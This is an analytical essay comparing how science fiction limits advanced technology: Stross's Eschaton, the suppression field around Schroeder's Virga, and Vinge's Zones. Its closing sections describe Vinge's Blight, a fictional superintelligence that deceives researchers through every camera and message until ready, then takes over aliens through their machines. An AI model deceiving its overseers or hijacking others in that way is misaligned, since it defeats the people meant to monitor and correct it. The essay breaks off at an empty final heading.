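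Hawking's conjecture that the laws of physics prevent time travel remains unproven. *Looping back to the past through free fall* (2024) points out that his argument treats matter by quantum rules but gravity by classical ones, so quantum effects may not prevent time loops. Support for the conjecture comes from individual cases. For instance, *Quasi-bound States of Scalar field inside the Dyonic Kerr-Sen Black Hole* (2026) finds instabilities that would probably wreck the time-loop region inside one theoretical type of black hole. General relativity by itself has exact solutions that contain time loops, known as closed timelike curves, so *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) looks for a modified theory of gravity with the protection built in.

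In *Optical time travel*, Bermudez and Leonhardt (2026) propose a laboratory test with light. A pulse travels along a glass fibre, which an amplifier connects to a loop. If the loop already contains light that matches the incoming pulse, the two cancel at the amplifier, and a copy of the pulse leaves the device before the original arrives. They calculate that with a tenfold gain the copy would be about 80 per cent faithful. But the amplifier and loop also act as a laser, which adds noise by amplifying the fluctuations of empty space. With a tenfold gain and no losses, their formula gives about 90 stray photons in each short segment of the signal after one trip round the loop, and this number grows tenfold with each further trip. They conclude that time travel is allowed only if it is imperfect and the machine runs briefly. The experiment would reproduce the instability that worried Hawking,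 but it wouldn't bend spacetime, so it couldn't settle whether a real time machine is possible.

Hawking also took the absence of tourists from the future as strong evidence for his conjecture. But by his own account, tourists couldn't visit a time before somebody built the first time machine, which weakens this evidence. Stross's universe would have no tourists either, because the Eschaton would have killed them.

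Humans would be better off if a law of physics prevented time travel instead of the Eschaton. The law would apply to the Eschaton as well, and no planet would be destroyed because its neighbours had tried to break it. But Stross couldn't use such a law and keep his starships as they are, because a law that reliably ruled out trips to the past would also have to stop some faster-than-light journeys.

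### Is a self-interested guardian more predictable?

If the Eschaton bans time travel to protect itself, any benefit to humans is a side effect. The ban covers only time travel because nothing else can hurt the Eschaton.

This makes the Eschaton easier to predict than a guardian that wants people to be happy. Happiness is hard to define, and a guardian that pursued it could find a reason to interfere in almost anything. A government that understands the Eschaton's motive can be fairly sure that it will ignore tax policy but act against a time machine.

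However, the Eschaton's motive is a better guide to what it will act against than the wording of its rule. A guardian that wants to survive will also act against experiments, plans and people who know too much. Anyone who looks for a loophole, as the New Republic's admirals may have done, misunderstands the rule's purpose.

The Eschaton also doesn't promise in its message that this will remain the only rule. If it decided that ordinary AIs were becoming dangerous, the same motive would lead it to ban them, even if people had obeyed it for centuries. People's freedom depends on their being harmless, so they could lose some of it as they became more capable.

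The best reason to expect the Eschaton to keep banning only time travel is that it may be growing faster than anyone who could threaten it. *Iron Sunrise* casts some doubt on this, because the ReMastered are planning a rival god, and TV Tropes lists their conflict with the Eschaton as an arms race and a cold war. A serious rival would give the Eschaton more to fear than time travel, and so more reason to ban other things.

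## How does Virga's sun keep advanced technology out?

Virga's central sun, Candesce, has a suppression field that stops certain kinds of technology from working. This means nobody has to find out who is planning to break the limit and decide what to do about them, as the Eschaton does to enforce its rule. For most people in Virga the limit might as well be a law of nature, but anyone who gets hold of Candesce's key can switch the field off.

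### A balloon full of air

SF Encyclopedia's *Schroeder, Karl* and the Locus review *Russell Letson reviews Karl Schroeder* both give the usual figure for Virga's diameter, 5,000 miles. The publisher's blurb gives three thousand kilometres. Schroeder admitted in an interview, VCTB's *Sense of Wonder*, that he couldn't say whether it was three thousand miles or five thousand. At 5,000 miles, Virga would have about a quarter of the Earth's volume. Its skin is made of fullerene, a form of carbon, and it orbits in the cold outer part of the Vega system.

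Schroeder explained the origin of the design in *Engineering Virga*. People who design space colonies usually imagine a rotating cylinder whose spin holds the inhabitants to its inner surface. In a very large cylinder, this leaves almost all of the volume as wasted empty space in the middle. Schroeder instead filled the whole thing with air, stopped it rotating, and let people spin whatever they want to have weight in. He considered this conservative. He kept the balloon under 10,000 kilometres only because he thought readers wouldn't believe in a bigger one, and later found a calculation that a ball of ordinary air could be almost 35,000 kilometres across before it began to collapse under its own gravity. Vinge checked the overall dynamics of Virga for him and concluded that they worked.

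Virga's people live in spinning, wheel-shaped towns. Macmillan's *Chapter One*, an extract from *Queen of Candesce*, describes these as seldom more than a mile across and often little more than rope and planking. In the opening chapters of *Sun of Suns*, which Schroeder has put on his website, jet engines have to spin up a small town called Gavin Town once or twice a day, and gravity is a public service that the authorities tax heavily.

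Virga also needs many suns because the balloon is so large. Scattering, dust and water droplets in the air would redden and smear sunlight from outside within a few hundred miles. A light bright enough to reach the centre would burn everything near the skin. Virga therefore has dozens of small suns, fusion reactors that burn boron, and each lights its own region. The inhabitants call the dark, freezing volumes between these regions Winter.

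Candesce is much more powerful, and Schroeder also uses it to keep Virga's air moving. Without circulation, the air would condense and freeze onto the outer skin, so he wanted a strong source of heat in the middle. He later realised that this might not work, because the circulation he had in mind depends on gravity, and Virga has almost none. One fix he suggested is that Candesce pushes the air around with streams of charged particles a thousand kilometres long. With either mechanism, nobody can safely end the suppression field by blowing up Candesce, because Candesce also keeps the air from freezing.

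Nations own the smaller suns, and a nation without one depends on its neighbours for light. *Sun of Suns* begins with the country of Aerie secretly building a sun to free itself from Slipstream, the stronger country that conquered it. Slipstream can ruin Aerie's harvests by shading Aerie's side of the existing sun. Slipstream discovers the project and attacks. The mother of the young hero, Hayden Griffin, dies when the defenders light the new sun rather than surrender it. Aerie can't simply build another, because the parts at the sun's core came from the distant countries around Candesce, and nobody living knows how to make them.

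### What fails and what still works

The Virgans fly on "bikes", metal barrels with a fan at one end and an alcohol burner in the middle. The rider pedals to start the fan, then lights the burner. Warships carry rockets and riflemen. The streets have gaslight, and the larger cities have cable cars and lifts. At Slipstream's admiralty, clerks read incoming reports while pages climb ladders to move model ships that hang from the ceiling. Elsewhere, a computer and a screen would do this work.

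Photography works too. A spy brings Venera Fanning, the wife of Slipstream's admiral, two pictures of a ship that dwarfs a town, and Griffin estimates its length from the vapour trails of the bikes around it. Ships cross the dark regions by following ropes from beacon to beacon. In the prologue to the last novel, *Ashes of Candesce (Excerpt)* (Schroeder, 2012), a party of sightseers visits a spot that no ship could have found without the rope.

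Neither radar nor the far more advanced equipment that visitors bring works in Virga. Keir Chen, a central character in *Ashes of Candesce*, grows up with "scry", a collection of processors, communication systems and interfaces that extends his mind, and a swarm of remote-controlled dragonflies that extend his senses. He loses both when he enters Virga. Letson compares the loss to an amputation, though Keir also discovers new kinds of experience.

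These examples don't fit a simple cut-off date. Radar dates from the 1930s, yet it fails a few hundred miles from fusion reactors that twenty-first-century engineers still can't build as power stations. The field doesn't suppress electricity either. Bikes have electric starters, passenger liners have floodlights, and the suns put so much charge into the air that Griffin trails a wire behind his bike to get rid of it. The technologies known to fail all gather or process information electronically. The field may be meant to stop these in particular, because a reactor can't become more intelligent than people, and the inhabitants would die without it.

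There is much less information about how the field produces this effect. Horton, in *Rich Horton Reviews Ashes of Candesce*, calls it "paradoxically high-tech", since only a very advanced machine could keep other advanced machines from working. *Ashes of Candesce*, a more sceptical review, criticises a device in the last book that rests on the mathematics of quantum gravity. The reviewer considers the device crucial to the setting but doesn't say what it does, so it may well be the explanation of the field. It appears in only one scene, and the reviewer found it completely unbelievable. Schroeder's pages of engineering, which cover light, air and electricity, never mention the field. He says there that he avoids impossible technologies unless he absolutely has to invent one, and the field may be the exception.

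Candesce's field does not extend into Aethyr, a second balloon attached to Virga, so the technologies the field suppresses work there. A group of refugees called the Renaissance has settled in Aethyr because its members need those technologies for a project of their own.

### Why anyone would build it

Schroeder gave Virga's people primitive technology before he had a reason for it. He had imagined something like Virga in an unpublished novel around 1990, and he later combined it with the comic idea of a jet engine with a saddle on it. He then had to explain why people living inside such a sophisticated machine used such primitive ones. He told VCTB that the real answer might be "because I wanted it to", but he didn't think this would satisfy anybody. He ended up inventing Artificial Nature, the technological order that surrounds Virga, as the explanation.

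Virga's builders remain a mystery for most of the series. Boing Boing (2007) mentions that they also made Spyre, a huge cylinder near Candesce that is falling apart by the time of the second book. Publishers Weekly's review of *Queen of Candesce* still treats Virga's origins and creators as an open question. In the fourth book, *The Sunless Countries*, a history tutor named Leal Maspeth pieces together what Virga is and what lies outside it. According to Tor Publishing Group's *Ashes of Candesce*, she is the first human in centuries to understand the threat that Artificial Nature poses, so the builders' descendants had kept the barrier against it but forgotten its purpose.

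The field is meant to keep Artificial Nature out, and it does so by disabling the technologies that Artificial Nature depends on. People can still cross the field and carry messages through it.

### The technological maximum

Artificial Nature comes from an idea that Schroeder calls the technological maximum. In a definition that Danaylov (2012) published alongside an interview in *Karl Schroeder*, Schroeder says a civilisation reaches this point when it has systems that can rapidly perform natural selection on technological designs. He then quotes a character from *The Sunless Countries*, who says nobody in the universe should be able to invent a machine that others can't duplicate.

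If a rival has a better engine, you can match it knowing only what it does, such as how much thrust it gives for its weight, without stealing the plans or understanding how it works. A computer generates thousands of random designs and tests each in simulation. It keeps those that come closest to the required thrust, makes thousands of slightly altered copies, and tests again. Because everybody has the same perfect model of physics, an engine that works in the simulation will also work in reality. The search eventually produces a design that matches the rival's, so the rival's lead lasts only as long as the search, which might be a week.

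When everyone can do this, no one keeps a technical advantage, and the character concludes that there is "a technological stalemate everywhere in the universe". Schroeder compares it to the biological stalemate on Earth before humans evolved, presumably meaning that whenever one species gained an advantage, the others evolved ways to counter it.

In Vinge's argument for the singularity, thinking minds outpace natural selection. Schroeder runs selection in a simulation, where it is as fast as thought and doesn't need a thinker. Good's ultraintelligent machine keeps extending its lead by designing its own successors, but at Schroeder's maximum, everyone else soon produces the same successors through blind search.

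The argument depends heavily on the phrase "fast enough calculation". Selection works well when a half-right design does a little better than a wrong one, because each improvement then guides the next. Some machines may have no half-right versions, and finding one of those would be like opening the lock in the time-loop example without the time loop. Simulation also takes computing power, so a civilisation with more computers would finish its searches sooner. Civilisations with the same designs could still differ in power, since a fleet with ten times as many ships as another would be stronger even if the ships were identical. The stalemate seems plausible as a tendency, but it is harder to believe that it would hold everywhere and for every device.

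Schroeder has a broader reason for expecting it. He told VCTB that natural selection seems more capable of originality than conscious thought, and that human creativity is probably an unconscious process of selection. He therefore thought the future belonged to "efficient reproducers, not efficient thinkers". He also rejected the claim that change is accelerating. He thought his great-grandparents' generation saw more change than anyone since, because they went from a nearly medieval way of life to electricity, radio and air travel in about twenty years.

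### From the maximum to Artificial Nature

If machines can evolve without an engineer, they can also keep evolving when nobody owns them. A machine that defends, repairs and copies itself will tend to outlast one that needs instructions. Over a long enough time, the result would look like a wilderness, with machines filling the places that plants and animals fill on Earth. This seems to be how the technological maximum leads to Artificial Nature, although Schroeder doesn't spell this out in his definition of the technological maximum.

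Letson illustrates his point with a passage about the gardens of Keir's home world. Anyone who tries to dig up a box tulip there sets off an alarm across a planetary network. Sirens sound, and the tulips' AIs send insults and slander to the gardener's scry. Finally, the tulips' shell companies hire lawyers and sue. The tulips have acquired whatever defences work, including lawsuits, without orders from a tyrant or a superintelligence.

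Reviewers' descriptions of Artificial Nature are hard to reconcile. Horton calls it essentially a purely virtual existence and contrasts it with minds that need real bodies, though he warns that Schroeder's version is more complex than that. Letson says it blurs the boundaries between the made and the grown, the sentient and the non-sentient, and eventually life and non-life. A Hardcover reviewer of *Ashes of Candesce* describes a culture focused on consciousness and a rival living culture that has none. Schroeder may be partly to blame. The sceptical reviewer who disliked the quantum gravity also thought that the last book explains Artificial Nature without really showing it, and that some aggressive oak trees and tulips didn't make a believable ecosystem.

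Schroeder doesn't object to mixing nature and technology as such. Alongside the technological maximum, he describes the Rewilding, in which people deliberately erase the distinction between nature and technology. A town that needs clean water might use the local wetlands instead of building a treatment plant, but it would still build a nuclear power station if no natural system could do the job. These people keep their own ambitions and decide which natural systems to work with, so they have much more say than those who live among the litigious tulips.

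### Why Artificial Nature wants Candesce

Artificial Nature wants to absorb Virga but can't while Candesce's field is running, which, according to Letson, is why it has to get control of Candesce. Nothing else in Virga would stop it, because Virga's navies fight with rifles and rockets and Artificial Nature has already evolved every useful weapon.

There may be another motive. In a universe where everyone can copy everyone else's machines, only a field that stops the machines altogether could upset the balance. If its makers could produce the field elsewhere, they could turn off Artificial Nature wherever they liked. Schroeder's comparison with biology also suggests this, since the stalemate among animals ended when humans arrived and changed what the competition was about.

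But the field is also a problem for the theory. It is a device, so at the technological maximum anybody should be able to evolve a copy, or a machine that works in spite of it. After centuries, Artificial Nature has apparently done neither. One possible answer is that its simulations rely on the sort of processing that the field prevents, so anything simple enough to work inside Virga is too simple to be part of Artificial Nature. Another is that its model of physics is imperfect and omits whatever the field exploits. Quantum gravity would have to explain that omission, and at least one reader wasn't persuaded.

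### The guards at the wall

The field limits what machines can do, while a secretive military force called the Virga Home Guard watches Virga's skin. The Guard patrols the sunless countries nearby, where, according to the reviewer Allbery, the rare visitors from outside come in. Letson calls the Guard half-mythical. Fantasy Literature's *The Sunless Countries by Karl Schroeder* reports that the government of Sere, a city in permanent darkness, insists the Guard is only a legend, even though Leal has seen its ships. Antaea Argyre and her sister had to track the Guard down before they could join, and Leal had told the sister that it didn't exist. The Guard later puts Antaea on trial and expels her.

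By the last book the Guard has come into the open, and people are afraid of it. In the prologue, Antaea goes to a reception in her old Guard uniform, which she no longer has the right to wear, and the diplomats and commanders there all stop talking when she walks in. A government official nervously checks that the Guard still approves of the story he is telling the press. Another guest, Jacoby Sarto, assumes that this government won't do even trivial things without the Guard's permission. When the Guard catches Antaea, its officers search her room, bruise her arm and order her to leave on the next ship. This is lenient, because people who impersonate the Guard usually disappear.

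The official's story concerns a "capital bug", a living creature the size of a city whose horns make a noise that kills anyone within a mile. A great voice has been heard in the dark near Sere, and whole towns have vanished. The government shows its guests a capital bug and claims that a stray one caused all the trouble. Sarto, however, has heard that a bug disappeared from a warmer region about a month earlier, after witnesses saw ships circling it and heard artillery. Antaea thinks the horns of the bug on display look shot up. The publisher's blurb for *The Sunless Countries* attributes the voice to a being called the worldwasp, which has been trying to get a message across.

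Not everything that lives near the wall is an enemy. Allbery lists the precipice moth among the creatures of the sunless countries, and Fantasy Literature's reviewer says that the truth about Virga's history reveals possible allies as well as enemies. In the final book, the living culture without consciousness offers Virga an alliance against Artificial Nature. Leal becomes the spokeswoman for an alien civilisation, probably the same one.

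Most Virgans know very little about this. Griffin learns about Artificial Nature only because he meets someone from outside Virga. In Sere, a religious movement called the Eternists teaches that Virga has always existed and is the whole universe, which would mean that nobody built it and there is nothing outside to keep out. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Sunless Countries* describes how the Eternists confiscate books and censor the news. They also force through a referendum that lets voters settle scientific questions. Leal is exiled for working out the truth.

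One advantage of this ignorance is that people who have never heard of the field don't look for its switch. But it also means that anyone who finds the switch has little idea what they are risking.

### How an admiral switched it off

Admiral Chaison Fanning, Venera's husband, finds it. Slipstream's ruler orders him to move the fleet against a neighbouring country, Mavery. Venera's spies have discovered that this dispute is a distraction, and that a more dangerous enemy, Falcon Formation, is building cruisers and the enormous ship in the photographs. The shipyard is hidden in a region of unbreathable air. Fanning secretly takes part of the fleet to attack the shipyard.

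Fanning is badly outmatched, so he detours to look for a fabled treasure. The map to it is in a station on Virga's skin. The treasure includes the key to Candesce, which he plans to use to turn off the suppression field for the length of one battle so that his ships can use radar. Everyone else has to rely on their eyes in Virga's cloud and darkness, so radar would give him an overwhelming advantage.

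Aubri Mahallan, the armourer on Fanning's ship, the *Rook*, builds the radar sets. She comes from outside Virga and tells Griffin she was exiled there for trying to overthrow Artificial Nature. She, Griffin and Venera take the key into Candesce while Fanning goes to meet the enemy. Mahallan switches off the field so the radar works. Fanning's ships badly damage Falcon Formation's fleet, but he eventually rams his own ship into the giant one.

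Mahallan then refuses to switch the field back on because Artificial Nature has wired her to keep it off. With the field gone, Artificial Nature begins to enter Virga. Venera kills Mahallan and restores the field. Griffin and Venera escape on his bike just before Candesce re-ignites.

Fanning wanted radar to give a few ships an advantage for a few hours. To get it, he removed the protection of everybody in Virga, most of whom had never heard of Slipstream. The barrier had already let in the person who would keep it down, because it stops machines and she was a human with an apparently sincere grievance against Artificial Nature.

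The brief shutdown has lasting consequences. According to the publicity page for *Ashes of Candesce*, Artificial Nature first tried to breach Virga's walls five years before the last book, setting off wars and a revolution. Venera, meanwhile, has fallen onto Spyre with the key. There she realises that it could unlock long-lost technology and destroy entire worlds. Her arrival upsets the balance of power among Spyre's tiny, suspicious nations.

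### The last battle

Artificial Nature can't force its way back into Virga, so it now sends agents and looks for Virgans who will let it in. Its most important ally is Inshiri Ferance, who expects joining it to let her take over the world. The publicity page leaves open whether her cousin Jacoby Sarto, a former despot, will save Virga or seize it for himself.

Leal, Antaea, Keir and the Fannings try to build an alliance against them among Virga's many nations. Keir has largely lost his past because he has been growing younger, but that past proves vital to the struggle. Hardcover's reviewer notes that the heroes end up on both sides, each fighting for what seems best. The argument isn't entirely one-sided, since Horton points out that the field also shortens people's lives and stunts their knowledge.

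The series ends with a huge battle around Candesce and a chase into the heart of a working fusion reactor. The defenders of Virga win, and Hardcover's reviewer thinks they do so partly through cruelty and exploitation that Schroeder doesn't seem to notice. Artificial Nature's attempt to absorb Virga presumably fails along with Ferance's side. The reviewers don't reveal the terms of the peace, including whether the field runs exactly as before and who keeps the key.

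### A limit with an owner

Vinge objected that competition would defeat any ban on thinking machines. Candesce's field meets that objection as long as nobody can turn it off. Slipstream and Falcon Formation can't race each other to build computers, however much they hate each other. Once there is a key, they can compete again, for a prize larger than any single invention. Fanning is a competent officer with a smaller fleet in this episode, not a villain or a convert to Artificial Nature, and there will always be somebody in his position.

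Candesce needs a key because it is a machine, and machines need repairs. If its heating or its field went wrong and nobody could get inside, everyone in Virga might die. But an admiral could use the same key, and Candesce cannot distinguish an admiral from a repair crew. The Eschaton could, and because it knows its survival is at stake, it would not lend anyone its powers, even briefly. In Vinge's Slow Zone, nobody has found a way to reach whatever imposes the limits on technology.

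Hiding the key was a reasonable second-best, and it seems to have worked for a long time. But whoever finds the map can get the key, and by then the people who knew why it was hidden may be dead. The Home Guard could hold it instead, but then every nation in Virga would depend for its survival on a secret force that makes people disappear and answers to no nation.

In *Sun of Suns*, the field comes back on because Venera Fanning is in the room, happens to want Virga to survive, and doesn't hesitate to kill. For a few minutes, she alone decides whether Virga will continue to exist. She blackmailed her father at sixteen, runs a private spy network without her husband's knowledge, and strikes Hardcover's reviewer as a sociopath.

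## How do Vinge's Zones limit minds and machines?

In Vinge's galaxy, what a mind or a machine can do depends on where it is. A computer that could run a warship in one region may be useless closer to the galaxy's core. Nobody has a key like Candesce's to control these limits, and the characters of *A Fire Upon the Deep* treat them as a natural condition and build ships to suit them. Near the end of the novel, though, a device moves one of the boundaries between regions, which saves a planet but ruins a large part of the galaxy.

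### The four Zones

The Zones are nested shells around the centre of the galaxy. EBSCO compares their shape to a child's spinning top. The characters speak of going down towards the core and up away from it, so the Unthinking Depths are at the bottom and the Transcend is at the top.

| Zone | Minds | Machines | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Simple creatures; human intelligence fails near the edge | Only simple ones work | Crews and computers stop functioning |
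| Slow Zone | Up to human level | No superhuman AI, and at most limited AI | Slower than light; the best ships reach about 0.3 of its speed |
| Beyond | Natural minds no cleverer than in the Slow Zone | Better the higher they are; antigravity works | From one light year a day at the bottom to about twenty an hour in the middle |
| Transcend | Powers | Superintelligence | Faster still |

Macmillan puts almost all of the galaxy's mass and stars in the Unthinking Depths. Intelligence fades gradually near the edge, as Pham Nuwen recalls in *Chapter 7* of the annotated edition. Pham worked for the Qeng Ho, a fleet of human traders in the Slow Zone, and joined a twenty-ship expedition to find more advanced civilisations. Its captain reasoned that the oldest races would live near the core, where the stars are closer together and black holes could supply power.

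The expedition spent a thousand years travelling 250 light years inward. Then the ships began to lose contact with one another, sometimes without warning and sometimes after signs of computer failure or "gross incompetence". The survivors guessed that the ships had some faulty component in common. Pham remembers that by the end they were "staggering around at about IQ 60". He also remembers fooling with the life support system, and he thinks that killed them. The Depths are especially dangerous because people there lose the intelligence they need to work out what is wrong.

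People in the Slow Zone can think as well as they can anywhere. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian in the Beyond, knows that her own people have no more natural intelligence than the "primitives" below them, just better machines and faster ships. In the Slow Zone, the Qeng Ho had several hundred ships and had settled thirty worlds in almost three thousand years. The narrator calls them "as extravagant a civilization as can ever exist in the Slowness". Their captains slept for decades between stars and arrived with goods and information that might be dangerously out of date.

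Readers disagree about how much artificial intelligence the Slow Zone allows. Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future*, says AI is flatly impossible there. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* says the Zone allows limited AI, and Macmillan calls self-conscious AI deeply unlikely. In a note at the end of Chapter 7, Vinge wrote that he thought machines of human intelligence ought to work in the Slow Zone, but that nobody there could practically build one from scratch, because the computing would take longer than a civilisation normally lasts. If so, the Slow Zone might allow an artificial mind that somebody had brought down from the Beyond. But Vinge marked the note as a possible inconsistency and wasn't sure how serious it was. All four sources agree that nobody can have a superhuman machine there.

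Most of the novel takes place in the Beyond. A ship covers one light year a day at the bottom of the Beyond and about twenty an hour in the middle. A journey of thirty light years, which would take a Qeng Ho ship a century, would take a month at the bottom and an hour and a half in the middle.

Machines are also better higher up, so people in the lower Beyond buy technology from the upper Beyond. Ravna works at Relay, a communications centre in the Middle Beyond that handles two per cent of all traffic on the Known Net, a network of hundreds of millions of worlds. Relay's docks stretch for a thousand kilometres and float above a planet on millions of hectares of antigravity fabric. On Ravna's home world, a square metre of this fabric costs about an academic's annual income and might not last a year. Replacing Relay's worn-out fabric takes more trade with the High Beyond than most star clusters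 could afford.

SF Encyclopedia says that AIs in the Beyond can be superhuman, but according to Chapter 7, "you had to go to the Transcend to build truly superhuman minds." The word "truly" may mean that machines in the Beyond can still beat people at particular tasks.

Vinge doesn't explain why the same limit should apply to both starships and intelligence. In his notes he asks whether he has made the connection plausible enough, and an adviser who signs as jrf replies, "Not really, so far."

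### Powers

Few of the Powers, the superintelligences of the Transcend, stay in communication with the Beyond for more than five or ten years. The staff at Relay jokingly call one that has done so for eleven years Old One. Nobody knows whether Powers die, lose interest or turn into something else. Ravna prefers the simplest explanation, that intelligence speeds up change. Animals can change only as fast as they evolve, while a species with human intelligence reaches the limit of its Zone within a few thousand years. The Transcend has no such limit, so a mind there can keep changing until it has nothing left to say to anybody below. This is Vinge's technological singularity, confined to one part of the galaxy.

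Old One deals with the Beyond as a customer. It sends a ship to Relay, searches the archive, offers to buy Pham and soon takes up almost five per cent of the centre's capacity. It can outbid anyone in the Middle Beyond, but Ravna's manager would like to get rid of it because Relay will still need its ordinary customers after Old One has gone. No payment from a Power would keep its value that long. Some "magic" automation from the Transcend might work at Relay, but nobody could rely on it for long.

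One character compares the lower Zones to the deep ocean and the Powers to beings on the surface. The Powers can't effectively reach the people below, although they fish for them and sometimes poison the upper levels. A machine can act as the poison, because some devices that can be made only near the top still work farther down.

### Crossing a boundary

Ships can move up and down in the Beyond, but a ship designed for one height works badly at another. *Chapter 33* describes the *Ølvira*, a warship built to defend Sjandra Kei, the group of human worlds that Ravna comes from. At the height it was built for, one pilot can fight a battle with help from the ship's AIs and more than ten thousand seeker bombs, each smarter than an ordinary freighter's drive. As the *Ølvira* goes down, its processors slow or stop. Near the bottom, it is five light years behind a group of converted freighters,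 which are clumsy and each need a crew of dozens, but still work. An officer on the *Ølvira* now has to monitor signals himself, a tedious job that the ship used to do.

The *Out of Band II*, which carries Pham and Ravna towards the bottom of the Beyond, deteriorates less predictably. Pham distrusts two of the crew, so he adds his own security measures to software that the descent has already made unreliable. When he then installs a program meant for the Bottom, the ship dumps half its water into space and its automatic guns set fire to the workshop. The status displays keep repeating old reports, and the crew find out only because they hear banging in the corridor. In his note, Vinge calls the fire "sort of a reverse deus ex machina". The fire let him remove abilities that were causing inconsistencies elsewhere in the story.

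The boundary with the Slow Zone is hard to detect from a distance, and it moves. Even at the Qeng Ho's top speed, a ship that ends up on the wrong side needs more than three years to travel a light year that would otherwise have taken a day. Ships that work near the boundary carry equipment for freezing the crew and a ramscoop, an engine that collects its fuel from the thin gas between stars. The crew can usually get home, but what they know may be years out of date.

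A Power would lose much more by coming down. Before it dies, Old One loads programs, which the novel calls godshatter, into Pham's brain. Running them takes over his mind for hours at a time and leaves him staring blankly at a display. A few hours of this may produce one instant of thought at a Power's level, and he can't consciously remember it. Pham describes the godshatter as narrow, not alive and maybe not very smart.

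Going up into the Transcend is also dangerous, because a computer that people bring with them may become a Power. The people themselves don't become Powers just by arriving. The disaster in the novel begins roughly this way.

### One limit, two points of view

People in the Beyond know that machines can be cleverer farther up, and they organise their lives around the Zones. They build ships for particular heights and pay more for machines from farther up. Relay, 20,000 light years off the plane of the galaxy, makes its money from its clear line of sight to thirty per cent of the Beyond.

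People in the Beyond know little about who lives below them. None of them had heard of the Qeng Ho until Pham woke up, even though the Qeng Ho had been trading for nearly three thousand years. Little traffic comes down from the Beyond either, so the Zones also explain why people on Earth have never met anybody more advanced.

The characters of *A Deepness in the Sky*, which SF Encyclopedia dates to some 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, assume that the limits of the Slow Zone apply throughout the universe. Their ancestors tried for thousands of years to build thinking machines and faster-than-light ships, which people now call failed dreams. Their conclusion is reasonable, because such a long record of failure would be good evidence of impossibility if the laws of physics were the same everywhere, and they have no reason to suspect that they are failing because of where they live.

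They do come across two clues. Two human expeditions travel to a star that goes dark for most of every 250 years, which SF Encyclopedia takes to be an artefact from the Beyond. The spider-like aliens on its planet also find an antigravity material, which Walton guesses came from the Beyond. The Spiders, who are newer to advanced technology than the humans, accept it readily because they haven't yet learned what is supposed to be impossible.

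The star is very close to the edge of the Beyond. According to SF Encyclopedia, the characters never discover this, and at the end the remaining space travellers choose the wrong direction for their next journey. A younger Pham is among them, hoping to find something greater near the core. Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) argues that the book is a tragedy only because it is a prequel. Readers of the earlier novel know about the Zones, but the characters don't.

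A reader's review on the website Stratigery complains that even the people who know about the Zones take them for granted, when such enormous consequences for every civilisation should have inspired curiosity and science everywhere. The criticism is fair, because hardly anyone in the novel investigates the Zones. Chapter 41 partly answers it. Pham says there that even Old One, a Power, could only guess at what lay behind the Zones, so a university in the Middle Beyond probably had little chance of finding out.

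### Did somebody make the Zones?

Walton states as fact that superhuman intelligences divided up the galaxy. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, says only that the novels hint at a distant godlike power that maintains the limit. In 1992, Kirkus Reviews attributed the Zones to "an unknown being or force", and the publisher's blurb says that nobody knows what strange force is responsible.

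Most of the evidence for beings beyond the Powers comes from the climax in Chapter 41, where Pham uses a device called Countermeasure to move the Slow Zone's boundary. He says "something beyond the Powers" designed it. He suggests that the device may be signalling to these beings, or that it may set off a much larger reaction, as an insect bite does. A little later he says something very far away has heard him and is coming. TV Tropes infers that there may be "powers beyond powers" who made the Zones or can manipulate them.

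Countermeasure shows that somebody knew how to move a boundary, but not that anyone created it, just as people can dam a river they didn't make. Pham's comparison with an insect bite also allows for an automatic reaction, like skin swelling. And Pham isn't an ideal witness, because he is dying, a machine has grown into his chest, and he has a dead Power's programs in his head.

Vinge's working notes don't settle the question. In the notes to Chapter 41, one line reads "Notion that the Zones must be sentient". Another, about why somebody had stored Countermeasure in an archive, mentions the idea that the "Something" is not directly sentient. In a third, he teased himself for having "pulled one Power beyond the Powers rabbit out of the hat", which at least suggests he had such a being in mind. He also wondered whether the ending was still too unexplained, and reminded himself to leave as many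 options as possible for sequels. In his introduction, he warned that later books might contradict the notes.

On balance, the evidence in the novel favours some superhuman involvement, though Smith's word "hinted" describes it better than Walton's certainty. There is even less evidence of a purpose. Smith describes the Slow Zone as an incubator, where civilisations must develop slowly and become distinctive before they escape to regions that allow godlike AI. This describes the Zone's effect well, but if its makers intended it to protect young civilisations, it is hard to see why they also made it possible for somebody to engulf thousands of inhabited worlds, as Pham is about to do.

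### The Blight

The novel's villain comes from the Transcend, and the Zones eventually stop it. People from the Straumli Realm, a human colony in the High Beyond, wake it. They find a long-lost archive and set up a laboratory to study it on a planet that EBSCO places barely inside the Transcend. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* says they hope the archive's information will make their whole culture rich. The publisher's blurb instead describes a warlike Straumli Realm using an ancient artefact as a weapon. That version appears to come from an abandoned draft, since Vinge says in his introduction that he first imagined the Realm as an empire trying to avoid losing a war.

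The archive contains the instructions for a malevolent superintelligence, later known as the Blight, which has been dormant for five billion years. In lines from the novel's prologue quoted in an online discussion, the laboratory's network transcends "almost without the humans realizing". Until the Blight is ready to act, it will lie to the researchers through every camera and every message from home. The researchers try to flee in two ships. The Blight destroys one, but the other escapes towards the bottom of the Beyond, carrying Countermeasure and the researchers' children in coldsleep. It lands on the home world of the Tines, doglike aliens whose packs each form a single person.

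The Blight then spreads through the upper Beyond. A military corporation called Sandor Arbitration Intelligence posts one of the best analyses of it on the Known Net, in a message titled *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*. By then the Blight has stolen several archives, wrecked the network in the High Beyond and murdered at least three Powers. Sandor thinks others have been almost as powerful, and is more worried that the Blight doesn't change. Other Powers soon move on, but Sandor sees no sign of development in this one and fears it may never lose interest in controlling the High Beyond.

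The boundary of the Transcend prevents people in the Beyond from building a superintelligence, but it doesn't stop an existing one from sending fleets and agents down to them. The Beyond's usual protection is that Powers soon lose interest. The Blight destroys Relay and kills Old One.

The Blight also has agents who don't know what they are. The Skroderiders are plantlike aliens who depend on wheeled machines, called skrodes, for memory and movement. Someone gave them these machines long ago, and the Blight helped with the design. It can use a skrode to take over its rider, as it does with Greenstalk, a crew member of the *Out of Band II*. The Blight laid this trap before it went dormant, and the trap works far below the Transcend because skrodes can operate there.

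Sandor also guesses that the Blight had appeared once before and that somebody had defeated it. In its account, the victors destroyed every copy of the Blight's instructions they could find and distributed a defence program widely in case they had missed one. The Straumli researchers then had the bad luck to find a copy and wake both the Blight and the defence. Sandor compares this to a problem in network security, where nobody can be sure they have removed every copy of a malicious program. The defence turns out to be Countermeasure, which Sandor assumes went to the bottom of the Beyond because no Power would think to look for it there.

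### The surge

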